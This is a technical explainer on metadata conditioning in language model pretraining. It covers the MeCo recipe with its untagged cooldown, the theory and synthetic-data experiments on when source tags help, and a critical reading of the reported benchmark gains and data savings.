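# Metadata conditioning in language model pretraining, with a final phase of untagged text

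## What metadata conditioning is and how the training is done

Metadata conditioning is a way of pretraining a language model in which each training document carries a short label, called a *tag*, usually in front of the text. The tag contains *metadata*, which is information about the document that isn't part of its text, such as its source website, topic, or quality score. The model learns to predict the document given the tag. People mostly use language models without supplying a tag, so the best-known version of the method, MeCo (Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown, from a group at Princeton University), ends with a *cooldown*, a stretch of training on untagged text.

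### Pretraining on bare text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Pretraining, the long first stage of its training, runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the network's parameters so that the token which actually comes next gets a higher probability. For a document $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the model computes

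$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

and training minimises the loss $-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, added up over the whole corpus. The formula has no place for the origin of $x$.

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. Dataset builders strip out boilerplate, remove near-duplicates and low-quality pages, and tokenize the rest. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) observes that work on making pretraining efficient has mostly focused on which web pages to keep and how many. The crawler records each page's address, but preprocessing usually discards the source, author, date and topic, so the model sees only the text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) calls this practice "context-free". It is understandable, since the training objective needs only the text and users' prompts don't come with URLs.

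Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, points out that some of the evidence inside the text is also lost, because training pipelines often cut documents at arbitrary places, even in the middle of a paragraph. An example can then start well after the title or opening lines that would have shown where it came from.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced MeCo, gives the example of four web pages about the Apple executive Tim Cook: a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore"), a biography ("Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple"), an interview and a financial report. A person who lands on any of these pages knows almost at once what sort of page it is and interprets its sentences accordingly. Standard pretraining treats all four as equivalent samples of text. Gao and colleagues argue that this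 ignores a cue that would help the model make sense of the page, and that the finished model may not reliably produce the right behaviour for a task, such as humour for one and factual accuracy for another.

### What a tag changes in the prediction

A model without tags isn't helpless here, because the text itself usually shows what kind of text it is. A standard identity from probability theory makes the comparison exact. If the corpus mixes several sources $f$, then the correct prediction for the next word $x$ is

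$$p(x \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{f} p(x \mid \text{context}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{context}).$$

The first factor is the prediction if the source is known, and the second is the probability of each source given the text so far. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a toy corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit pages. A tag supplies the source $f$, so the second factor drops out and the prediction becomes $p(x \mid \text{context}, f)$.

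Suppose some word has probability 0.6 at a given point in an encyclopedia article and 0.1 at the same point in a joke forum, and the context so far fits both equally well. The untagged prediction is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35.$$

With the encyclopedia tag in front, the model gives the word a probability of 0.6. If the page is from the encyclopedia and the word does come next, the loss on that word is 0.74 bits with the tag and 1.51 bits without it.

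The advantage shrinks as the model reads more of the document. After that one word, the odds move from even to 6 to 1 in favour of the encyclopedia, and the untagged prediction for a second word with the same pair of probabilities is already 0.53. After three such words it is just short of 0.6. Real sources are far more numerous and overlap far more than these two, so the untagged model takes longer to catch up, but a tag still helps most at the start of a document and least deep inside a long one.

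Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, write the identity in a more general form and interpret it as two separate skills: inferring the source from the prompt and predicting text given the source. Tagged training makes the second skill easier to learn because the tag supplies the source. But the model also gets less practice at inferring the source, and an untagged prompt requires both skills. Castillo and colleagues draw another consequence from the same formula. When a model has to infer the source, whoever writes the context controls that inference, so a few Reddit-like sentences might put the model into what they call a "Reddit mode".

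The identity describes correct predictions for any mixture of sources, but it doesn't show that a trained network contains anything like a separate estimate of the source. Only measurements of the network can settle that. Real tags also seldom identify the source as precisely as in the toy case. The tag "en.wikipedia.org" doesn't show whether the article is about a chemist or a volcano, so even a tagged model has to infer a good deal about the kind of page it is. Higuchi and colleagues allow for this in their version, where the tag narrows the range of possible sources and the model has to infer the rest from the text.

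### The MeCo recipe

Putting labels in front of training text predates MeCo. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model with "control codes" before its text, including the URLs of web documents, so that users could choose the style and content of the output. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) placed a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line of code, based on an automatic score for faults such as toxicity. For MeCo, Gao and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary web-scale pretraining to improve general performance, and added the cooldown.

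Their procedure goes as follows.

1. Cut the document's URL down to its domain name. A page at en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates gets "en.wikipedia.org".
2. Write the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org", then a blank line, then the document. For other kinds of metadata, replace the word "URL" with the name of that kind.
3. Pack the documents into sequences of 8,192 tokens. Start every sequence at the beginning of a document, even if this wastes some text, and block attention between documents that share a sequence.
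4. Train on next-token prediction, counting the loss on the document's tokens and leaving out the tag's.
5. At 90% of the training steps, stop adding tags. Train on bare documents for the last 10%.
6. At the switch, keep the parameters, the state of the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule as they are, and use documents that the model has not seen before.

The main experiment uses 160 billion tokens, the first 144 billion tagged and the last 16 billion untagged. The method needs no extra model, and it takes almost no extra computation because the tags add only a few tokens per document.

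Step 4 is *loss masking*. With $M$ for the tag and $x$ for the document, the masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log p(x_t \mid M, x_{<t}).$$

The model reads the tag and learns to use it, but the tag's tokens are masked out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Gao and colleagues chose this because training on the tag's tokens slightly hurt benchmark performance in preliminary runs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used both methods in a much larger project, described in *Step 3.5 Flash*. They pretrained a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer StepFun with the full loss, tags included, for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then switched to the masked loss. They hypothesize that the model had already learned to use the tags by then, so the rest of the training could focus entirely on predicting the text.

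The packing rules in step 3 are not specific to metadata, and Gao and colleagues also apply them to their standard, untagged model. Blocking attention between documents made training 25% faster for a 1.6-billion-parameter model and raised the standard model's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 55.7, while the MeCo model's score rose only from 56.6 to 56.7. The 1.0-point gain that Gao and colleagues report for MeCo is therefore measured against the stronger of the two baselines. The gain would have been 1.6 points if they had left cross-document attention on, as many training pipelines do.

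MeCo includes the cooldown because a model trained only on tagged documents does worse when the tag is missing. Only the data changes at the switch. The optimizer, AdamW, keeps its running averages of past gradients for every parameter, and the learning rate continues on the same schedule, which climbs over the first 5% of training and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. At the 90% mark the rate is already down to about 12% of the peak, so it stays low and nearly flat during the untagged phase. "Cooldown" here refers to that untagged phase, though many people use the word for the decay of the learning rate, which in MeCo starts long before the tags disappear. Step 6 uses fresh documents so that the model doesn't train again on text it has already seen with tags.

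Another way to get a model used to missing tags is *interleaving*. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi mix tagged and untagged documents in a 90:10 ratio throughout training. They put the tag between two special marker tokens, and in untagged documents they keep the markers with nothing between them. One practical advantage is that any intermediate checkpoint works without tags, whereas a MeCo checkpoint first needs its own cooldown. The proportion of untagged text varies a lot between experiments. Higuchi and colleagues hide the tag in half of their training examples, while Korbak and colleagues leave only 1% of sentences untagged.

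### Kinds of tag

| Tag | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Full URL | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | The crawler records it |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | The first part of the URL |
| Topic | health | A classifier reads the page |
| Format | news article | A classifier reads the page |
| Quality score | 4 out of 5 | A model grades the page |

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues note that a URL's domain name tends to indicate a page's format and quality, while the part after it usually indicates the topic. To label topic and format, their paper and the earlier *URLs Help, Topics Guide* use WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers with 24 categories each, which gives 576 combinations. Both papers call the topic and format labels "domain information", though the term has nothing to do with domain names.

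The quality scores in the two papers come with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Its makers had a Llama 3 model grade more than 400,000 pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational), then trained a small model to imitate those grades across the corpus. They kept only pages that scored 3 or more, so the score rounded to a whole number is always 3, 4 or 5. *Beyond URLs* also tries a finer version, the raw score times ten.

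These tags differ in how finely they divide a corpus. A three-valued score divides it into three large groups. Domain names divide it much more finely. In DCLM, the filtered web corpus behind most of the MeCo experiments, the most common domain, en.wikipedia.org, accounts for only 0.256% of documents. The tags also differ in how much computation they take to produce. URLs take none, but Gao and colleagues also tried free-form topics such as "technology leader biography", which they got by prompting a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

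Developers can combine several kinds of metadata in one tag. The tag in *Step 3.5 Flash* gives content type (code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. A tag can also go after the document, where it can't help the model predict the text. For tags in that position, *Beyond URLs* includes the tag in the loss, so the model learns to predict it as a small extra task.

### How researchers test a tagged model

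A tag can be present in training, at inference (when someone uses the model), in both or in neither. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text with URL, country and continent tags, uses T+ or T− for training with or without tags, and I+ or I− for inference with or without them. Ordinary use of a MeCo model is T+/I−, or *untagged inference*. Putting a chosen tag before the prompt to steer the output, which Gao and colleagues call *conditional inference*, is T+/I+. The standard baseline is T−/I−. T−/I+ is an important control for claims about steering, because web text contains many URLs and a model trained without tags may still respond to "en.wikipedia.org" at the top of a prompt.

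*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.35, as in the first prediction of the encyclopedia example, would have a perplexity of about 2.9. At 0.6, as in the second, it would be about 1.7. A tagged model's perplexity *with* its tags tends to look good because the tags provide extra information about the text. A fair test of what the model has learned about language in general compares both models on untagged text.

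The other common measure is accuracy on benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science and common sense. In a *zero-shot* test the model sees only the question, while in a *five-shot* test it first sees five solved examples. Gao and colleagues report five-shot averages over ten benchmarks unless they state otherwise. The number of examples matters more for this method than for most, because tagged training gives the model less practice in estimating the factor $p(f \mid \text{context})$ in the identity. Five solved examples sharpen that factor by adding several hundred words of evidence about what kind of text the model is reading.

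There are three questions to ask about the method. The first is whether it saves data. Gao and colleagues found that their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched standard pretraining with 33% less data, but this is one recipe from one group, and the gain has to hold up elsewhere. The second is whether a tag chosen at inference shifts the output in the direction its source would suggest, and by more than it would shift a standard model's output. The third is how the method affects the model when people use it without a tag. The model's prediction is then a weighted sum over sources, and the model must again infer the weights from the context. It is not obvious in advance whether training on untagged text for the last ten percent is enough to teach it to do this well.

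## Theory and synthetic-data experiments on when tags should help

*Step 3.5 Flash* gives the usual explanation, that tags help by reducing uncertainty about the text that follows, which makes the next token easier to predict. This explains why a model trained with tags does well when it is given one, but not why it should still do better without one, which is how most people will use it. Tags can only improve the model's performance without them if they change what it learns.

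Researchers have studied when tags should help by proving theorems and by training models on artificial data, where they know exactly how each document was generated. Most of this work gives reasons to expect a lasting benefit, but Higuchi and colleagues also found that tags hurt performance on short prompts.

### What a missing tag costs an ideal predictor

In the example of the encyclopedia and the joke forum, a word had probability 0.6 with the encyclopedia tag and 0.35 without it, because the context fitted both sources equally well. Now suppose the untagged model has a long prompt that reads like an encyclopedia article, and this raises the probability of the encyclopedia to 0.95. The prediction becomes

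$$0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.575.$$

The tag now helps very little. If the word does come next, omitting the tag raises the loss by 0.06 bits, compared with nearly 0.8 bits when the prompt gave no clue. With a short prompt, most of that difference remains. How long a prompt needs to be depends on how strongly its words indicate the source. If every word multiplied the odds in favour of the encyclopedia by 1.1, it would take about 31 words to raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.95. Many zero-shot benchmark questions are shorter than that, while five solved examples are usually several times as long.

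*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that language models learn from examples in a prompt by inferring the concept the examples share. It suggests that models learn to do this in pretraining, because predicting a coherent document well requires inferring a hidden concept that runs through it.

All of this describes an ideal predictor, and a trained network might fall well short of one. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences of symbols and compared them with a Bayesian predictor given the kinds of source that exist and how common each is, but not which source produced the sequence. In one test, the training data was an equal mixture of three families of sources, with no labels. After four symbols, the loss of the four-layer transformers was within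 about 0.005 bits of the ideal. Ordinary next-token training can therefore teach a network to weigh possible sources almost perfectly without tags.

The networks had much more difficulty in another test, where they had to discover hidden structure. Each symbol stood for a pair of values, under a code that changed from one sequence to the next. Knowing the code saves an ideal predictor 27.5 bits over 1,024 predictions, but the saving shrinks to about 0.0005 bits by the last prediction. Two-layer transformers lost 105 to 108 bits more than an ideal predictor that also had to work out the code. Eight-layer transformers with four times as much training reduced this gap to between 8 and 10 bits.

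Feder and Urbanke didn't use tags, but their results suggest that an ideal predictor would gain little from a tag in a long document, while a network that is still bad at inferring where its text comes from could gain much more. A model partway through pretraining on thousands of websites may well be such a network.

### Junk text and knowledge capacity

The largest benefit from tags in this literature comes from an experiment on how many facts a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented large numbers of people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They used sentence templates to turn these facts into short biographies, then trained GPT-2-style models on them from scratch. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to recall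 as many as it did. When trained only on biographies, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter if it appeared 100 times.

They then diluted the data so that only an eighth of the training tokens came from the useful biographies, and the rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other invented people. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so training took eight times as long. There were too many junk people for the model to learn them. With 200,000 useful people, for instance, each junk person appeared 0.2 times on average.

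In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, junk training data cut the useful knowledge that the model stored by a factor of 20, from 1 bit per parameter to roughly 0.05. When they put one special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of 2, to roughly 0.5 bits per parameter.

| Training data | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored (no junk, 100 appearances = 1) |
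|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Junk, no token | 100 | 0.05 |
| Junk, no token | 300 | 0.33 |
| Junk, no token | 600 | 0.67 |
| Junk, no token | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| Junk, token on useful text | 100 | 0.5 |
| Junk, token on useful text | 300 | 1 |

The damage comes from junk facts that appear too rarely for the model to learn. When the other seven-eighths of the tokens described just 1,000 people over and over, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did with no junk at all, so dilution alone doesn't explain the gap. Poor tuning doesn't explain it either, because Allen-Zhu and Li searched harder for good training settings in the junk runs without the token than in the runs with it.

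The special token had no meaning at the start of training. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model learned on its own which text was worth learning from, and they expect domain names to have the same effect. A model would learn that pages tagged "wikipedia.org" are full of recurring facts, and would prioritize them.

That last step goes well beyond the experiment. The token was a perfect quality label, present on all of the useful text and none of the junk, whereas a real domain usually covers pages of mixed value. The useful and junk biographies also came from the same templates, so apart from the name, only the token showed which kind a biography was. Spam on the web is usually recognizable from its text, so a model can learn to identify it without tags. The experiment also had no cooldown, so it provides little evidence about how much of the benefit would survive a switch to untagged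 text. It is good evidence that a tag can affect what a model stores, but the factor of ten can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in ordinary pretraining.

### Learning from context that the loss leaves out

Allen-Zhu and Li don't explain how the token changes learning. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, offer a possible mechanism. They study a general version of loss masking, in which the text left out of the loss can be anything helpful, such as a worked example or a textbook excerpt. They count MeCo's URLs as one case.

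Their theory concerns an artificial translation task with $d+1$ alphabets of $n$ characters each. For each alphabet except the last, a phrasebook translates every pair of characters into a pair from the next alphabet. Each round of translation shifts the string one place to the left, moving the first character to the end, and then looks up each pair in the phrasebook. For example, "A B C D" becomes "B C D A", and the phrasebook replaces "B C" and "D A". The next round does the same to the result, using the next phrasebook. After $d$ rounds, every output character depends on $2d$ input characters. The model has to produce the final string without writing down the ones in between.

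Zhu and colleagues prove that learning this task from inputs and outputs alone can take at least $n^{\Omega(d)}$ samples, which is exponential in the number of rounds. The bound applies to methods that learn from averages over the data, including gradient descent. They then put the phrasebooks in the context and remove rules as training goes on. With this training, a search procedure in a simplified model of a transformer learns the task with $O(n^6 d \log d)$ samples, which grows only slightly faster than linearly in the number of rounds. For ordinary gradient descent, they prove a similar result only for two rounds, where $O(n^4)$ samples are enough, and conjecture that it holds for more.

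The theorem assumes that the model can already use *any* set of phrasebooks in its context, so it only has to learn to store one particular set in its parameters. If only one rule is missing from the context, any error in the output must come from that rule, and the gradient points to the right correction. If many rules are missing at once, their errors mix and the gradient becomes much less informative.

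Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using five rounds of translation. They first trained it on many random phrasebooks to teach it to use whatever phrasebooks it was given. Then they trained it on one fixed set and tested it with no phrasebooks in the context. It needed about a tenth as many examples as a model that never saw the phrasebooks during training. Dropping a random 20% of the rules from each training example was enough for perfect accuracy at test time. The method failed when the phrasebooks contained wrong rules, when the model hadn't first learned to use phrasebooks, or when every relevant rule was always in the context.

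In the last failure, the model stored a rule only if leaving it out raised the training loss. By the same reasoning, a model that always has the tag during training may not learn to work without it, because failing to do so doesn't raise the loss. This fits MeCo's need for a cooldown and the use of interleaving elsewhere.

The exponential saving is much less likely to carry over. Unlike a phrasebook, which contains the rules the model needs, "en.wikipedia.org" contains almost no information. The model has to learn from the documents themselves what tends to follow that string, so at the start of pretraining it doesn't meet the theorem's main assumption. The cleaner gradient could carry over. If a tag already accounts for a page's style and subject, less of the error on each token comes from not knowing what sort of page it is, and more comes from the facts and language the model still has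 to learn. This could plausibly explain the token's effect in the biography experiment too. But Zhu and colleagues measured gradient quality only in their simplified model, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the gains from URLs.

### Similar sources and shared learning

Tags could hurt learning if they led a model to treat each domain as a separate subject, because most domains contribute too few pages to learn much from. In *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address a version of this problem by comparing one model trained on $K$ labelled sources with $K$ separate models, each trained on a single source.

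For both options they prove an upper bound on the error, meaning the average distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The bound for the joint model, divided by the bound for the separate models, is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,\beta},$$

where $\beta$ runs from 0 for sources with nothing in common to 1 for identical sources. With ten sources, the ratio is 1 at $\beta = 0$, so joint training gains nothing. It falls to 0.74 at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 0.32 at $\beta = 1$. More sources help as well, though with diminishing returns. At $\beta = 0.5$, going from two sources to ten lowers the ratio from 0.87 to 0.74, and no number of sources can bring it below 0.71.

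The meaning of $\beta$ depends on the model. In a simple Gaussian case, it is the fraction of the mean's coordinates that all sources share. For a network that predicts text token by token, it is roughly the fraction of parameters that all sources share. Only the vector representing the label is specific to one source, so $\beta$ is close to 1 in a large network. This result is weaker than it looks because the theorem assumes that the network can represent every source exactly by changing only that vector, which already presupposes much of the similarity between sources.

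Wang and colleagues checked the pattern with image generators, treating each class of photograph as a source. The joint model did better in all eight comparisons. It improved a standard image-quality score by about 10% with ten similar classes of 1,000 images each, and by about 1% with three classes that were less similar and had 500 images each.

So labelled joint training helps when the sources are similar, if the alternative is a separate model for each source. Nobody pretrains language models that way. The alternative to MeCo is one model trained on everything without labels, which the theorem doesn't cover. Compared with that model, a tag adds nothing if two sources are identical, and adds little after the first few words if the sources are so different that those words identify the source. By the two-source formula, a tag helps most when sources look alike at the start but differ later,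 as the useful and junk biographies did. For metadata conditioning, the theorem is mostly reassurance that labels don't have to stop a model from applying what it learns about English in one domain to the others.

### The cost on short prompts

Higuchi and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens when a model trains with tags and then has to work without them. They generated their text with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols. Here is a tiny one, starting from the symbol S:

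- S becomes A B
- A becomes 0 0 or 1 1 1
- B becomes 0 1 or 1 0 1

If we choose between the options at random, this grammar produces 0001, 00101, 11101 or 111101. A second grammar differs only in its first rule, where S becomes B A, and produces 0100, 01111, 10100 or 101111. A tag could show which grammar a string comes from.

Suppose a model is given only the symbol 0, with no tag. Both grammars start with 0 half the time, so this symbol doesn't indicate which one produced the string. The next symbol is always 0 under the first grammar and 1 under the second, so the best untagged prediction is 50:50. With a tag, the model could predict the next symbol with certainty. After that second symbol, the string itself identifies the grammar and the tag is no longer needed.

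Higuchi and colleagues used grammars with five levels of rules and two alternative sets of rules at each level, for a total of 32 grammars. The strings were 32 to 243 symbols long. A tag identified the rules chosen at the first level, the first three levels or all five. The researchers trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each kind of tag, and another with no tags. In the tagged runs, a random half of the strings carried the tag and the other half had blank placeholders. This mixture continued throughout training, with no cooldown.

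Tested without tags, all the models had practically the same average loss. With tags, the tagged models did much better. The differences appeared when the models had to complete a string from its first few symbols. This table shows how often the result was grammatical, with no tag in the prompt:

| Levels revealed by the tag in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
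| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

On five-symbol prompts, training with detailed tags sharply lowered scores. On long prompts, tags for one or three levels raised scores by 2 to 7 percentage points. This gain is less certain than the loss on short prompts, because scores on the longer prompts typically varied by 2 or 3 points between repetitions. Training with the fullest tag did not clearly beat training without tags at any prompt length.

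Higuchi and colleagues also used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activations, to test whether the activations showed which grammar a string came from. On the first five symbols, the probes did better than chance for the untagged model but no better than chance for the models trained with three- or five-level tags. Most of the difference was gone by 50 or 100 symbols.

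They attribute this to the trade-off described earlier, that a model often given the source has less practice at inferring it. In the two-source example, a short prompt might contain a few faint clues that should raise the probability of the encyclopedia to 0.75. A model that uses the clues correctly gives the word a probability of 0.475, while one that misses them keeps the encyclopedia at 0.5 and gives the word 0.35. A long prompt contains enough clues for both models to raise the encyclopedia's probability to 0.95. If training with tags has also given the model a more accurate estimate of encyclopedia text, it now predicts better than the model trained without them.

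The measured losses are a problem for this account. If the tagged models couldn't identify the grammar after five symbols, they should have been worse at predicting the next one, but the loss at that position was 0.8866 for the model with five-level tags and 0.8867 for the model with none. At the other positions Higuchi and colleagues checked, the losses differed by at most 0.0005.

Part of the collapse may come from the way the models generated text. On one-symbol prompts, the models trained with one-level tags averaged 20%, with a spread of 40 points, as would happen if one run in five scored 100% and the others scored zero. All-or-nothing scores make sense if the models always picked the most probable symbol, because the same prompt would then always produce the same string. That string can be ungrammatical even if the model's probabilities are almost right on average. If the models did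 generate text this way, random sampling would have softened the collapse. The probe results don't depend on generation, though, and they still suggest weaker inference from short prompts.

Five symbols from one of these 32 closely related grammars also reveal little compared with five words of English, which usually reveal the language, the register and something of the subject. The harm to a real model should therefore be milder than a fall from 81% to zero. Higuchi and colleagues recommend avoiding tags that carry more detail than the model could infer from a typical prompt, and this advice doesn't depend on the exact size of the harm.

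### Predictions for real pretraining runs

This work suggests where the gains from tags should appear, but none of it predicts how much data a run like MeCo should save. If tagged training weakens inference from short prompts, then a tagged model used without tags should do relatively better on five-shot tests than on zero-shot ones. The one-point gain that Gao and colleagues report is a five-shot result, so it comes from the conditions in which, according to the theory, tags should look best.

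Average loss on untagged text should hardly change, as in the grammar experiment. The main MeCo run fits this, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.2 for standard pretraining. A benefit on benchmarks but not in perplexity is odd, but it isn't by itself evidence against the method.

The biography experiment implies that tags should help most with facts that are fairly rare in the training data. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, junk cut what the model stored by a factor of 20. When each appeared 1,000 times, junk cut it from about 2 bits per parameter to a little under 0.8, a factor of about 2.6, which leaves much less for a tag to restore. For the same reason, a corpus that mixes good and bad text should benefit more than a heavily filtered one.

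The theories differ on whether the wording of a tag should matter. The special token in the biography experiment had no meaning and worked by marking which documents belonged together. In the translation task, the model had to understand the helpful text. Replacing each URL with a meaningless code can distinguish between these explanations. Gao and colleagues tried this and concluded that the main role of the metadata is to group documents by source, which favours the simpler explanation.

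The theory covers the cooldown least, and only the translation experiments include anything like one. In their most efficient version, Zhu and colleagues gradually removed the rules over the first 60% of training and supplied none for the remaining 40%. MeCo instead drops all its tags at once and trains without them for only the last 10%. Higuchi and colleagues left half of their strings untagged throughout training and still saw the failure on short prompts, so a large share of untagged text doesn't prevent it by itself. MeCo's share is smaller, but it comes at the end, when the model has already learned what the different sources are like and mainly needs practice at telling them apart. The transformers that Feder and Urbanke trained learned that skill well from unlabelled data, given enough layers and training. If a tenth of the run is too little, the problem should appear first in zero-shot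 tests with short questions.

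## Pretraining runs that measure the saving in data

Suppose a tagged model reaches some benchmark score after $D_{\text{tag}}$ training tokens, and a standard model needs $D_{\text{std}}$ tokens to reach the same score. The saving in data is

$$s = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{tag}}}{D_{\text{std}}}.$$

Two research groups have measured the saving in data in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The Princeton group found a saving of 33% with MeCo. A group at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, found a saving of 40% by interleaving tagged and untagged text, but saw no gain when it tried MeCo. Both groups based their figures on a difference of about one percentage point in average accuracy on five-shot tests.

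### The main MeCo experiment

Gao and colleagues trained two 1.6-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens of DCLM, one with MeCo and one in the standard way. Tested without tags on ten benchmarks, the MeCo model averaged 56.7 and the standard model 55.7. They also trained a standard model on 240 billion tokens, and it averaged 56.7, so MeCo matched that average with 33% less data. MeCo also used 33% less computation, 1,536 GPU hours instead of 2,304.

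| Benchmark | What it tests | Standard, 160B | MeCo, 160B | Standard, 240B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 36.1 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 75.1 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 42.7 | 44.1 | 43.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 64.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuations | 66.7 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 46.0 | 51.2 | 49.8 |
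| PIQA | Physical common sense | 74.3 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Social IQA | Social situations | 54.2 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| WinoGrande | Resolving pronouns | 62.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 35.2 | 38.5 | 37.8 |
| **Average** | | **55.7** | **56.7** | **56.7** |

A comparison run improved the data instead of labelling it. A quality classifier ranked the documents in a pool of 250 billion DCLM tokens, and a standard model trained on the best 70% of them averaged 56.0. DCLM had already been built using the same classifier, so there was probably little low-quality text left to remove.

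Because 50% more data raises the score by only one point, a small error in the scores produces a large error in the estimated saving. If each further 50% of data adds another point, a gain of $g$ points corresponds to a saving of $1 - 1.5^{-g}$. The saving would then be 18% if MeCo's true gain were half a point, and 46% if it were a point and a half.

The scores during training give a second estimate of the saving. Gao and colleagues tested the standard model every 16 billion tokens and gave MeCo a separate 16-billion-token cooldown before each test. The two models' scores were close for the first half of the run, but MeCo led by 1.0 to 1.5 points from 96 billion tokens onwards. It averaged 55.4 at 112 billion tokens and 56.1 at 128 billion, so it would have passed the standard model's final score at around 119 billion, a saving of 26%. The true saving is probably larger, because the learning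 rate was still well above its final value at that point and scores tend to improve as it falls.

### Which benchmarks improved

MeCo's net gain across the benchmarks in the table is 10.0 points, and OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA account for 8.5 of them. On the other eight benchmarks, the average gain is only 0.2 points, and MeCo lowered the scores on CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQA.

Training on 240 billion tokens also helped most on OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, so this pattern isn't specific to tags. But on the other eight benchmarks, the extra 80 billion tokens added 0.5 points, and MeCo added about 40% as much. A calculation like the one above puts the saving on these benchmarks at about 15%, less than half the headline figure.

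TruthfulQA is a poor measure of the saving in data because more training can lower a model's score. Its questions concern popular misconceptions, which a model can learn from web text. The standard model's score fell from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 after 160 billion, but the model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a method reduces the amount of training needed.

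OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, and the standard model's score on it fell from 50.2 at 48 billion tokens to 44.2 at 128 billion within a single run. At 48 billion tokens, the standard model was two points ahead of MeCo. MeCo's final lead of 5.2 points could easily be a few points too large.

### Results by model size and corpus

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison at three other model sizes and on two other corpora. The last column of the table below leaves out OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA.

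| Model and corpus | Standard | MeCo | Gain, ten benchmarks | Gain, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 1.6B, DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| 3B, DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| 8B, DCLM | 57.8 | 58.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 1.6B, C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| 1.6B, RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 |

Every run used 160 billion tokens except the two that trained models with 8 billion parameters. Limited resources kept those two runs to 80 billion tokens, which is why their models score below the 3-billion-parameter ones. Both runs also used a lower learning rate because training was unstable.

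MeCo did better in all six comparisons, under both methods of averaging, which is the paper's best evidence that the effect is real. If tags made no difference, the chance of six wins out of six would be 1 in 64. Gao and colleagues suggest that models with billions of parameters gain more than smaller ones, but call the trend noisy. Gains of 0.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 at four sizes don't establish a trend, particularly when the largest model had half the data.

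OpenBookQA scores also rise in all six rows, with gains from 0.8 points on C4 to 5.2 in the main experiment. ARC-Easy scores rise in all six as well. Both benchmarks consist of simple science questions, so tags may help a model learn simple science facts in particular. TruthfulQA scores are less consistent. They rise by 7.5 points on C4, which is most of the total gain there, but fall at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

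The biography experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that tags should help more in a corpus that mixes good text with junk. Comparing RefinedWeb with DCLM is a rough test of this, because DCLM is a filtered version of RefinedWeb. DCLM gains slightly more from tags on all ten benchmarks taken together, but RefinedWeb gains slightly more on the reduced set of eight. These differences are too small to confirm or refute the prediction.

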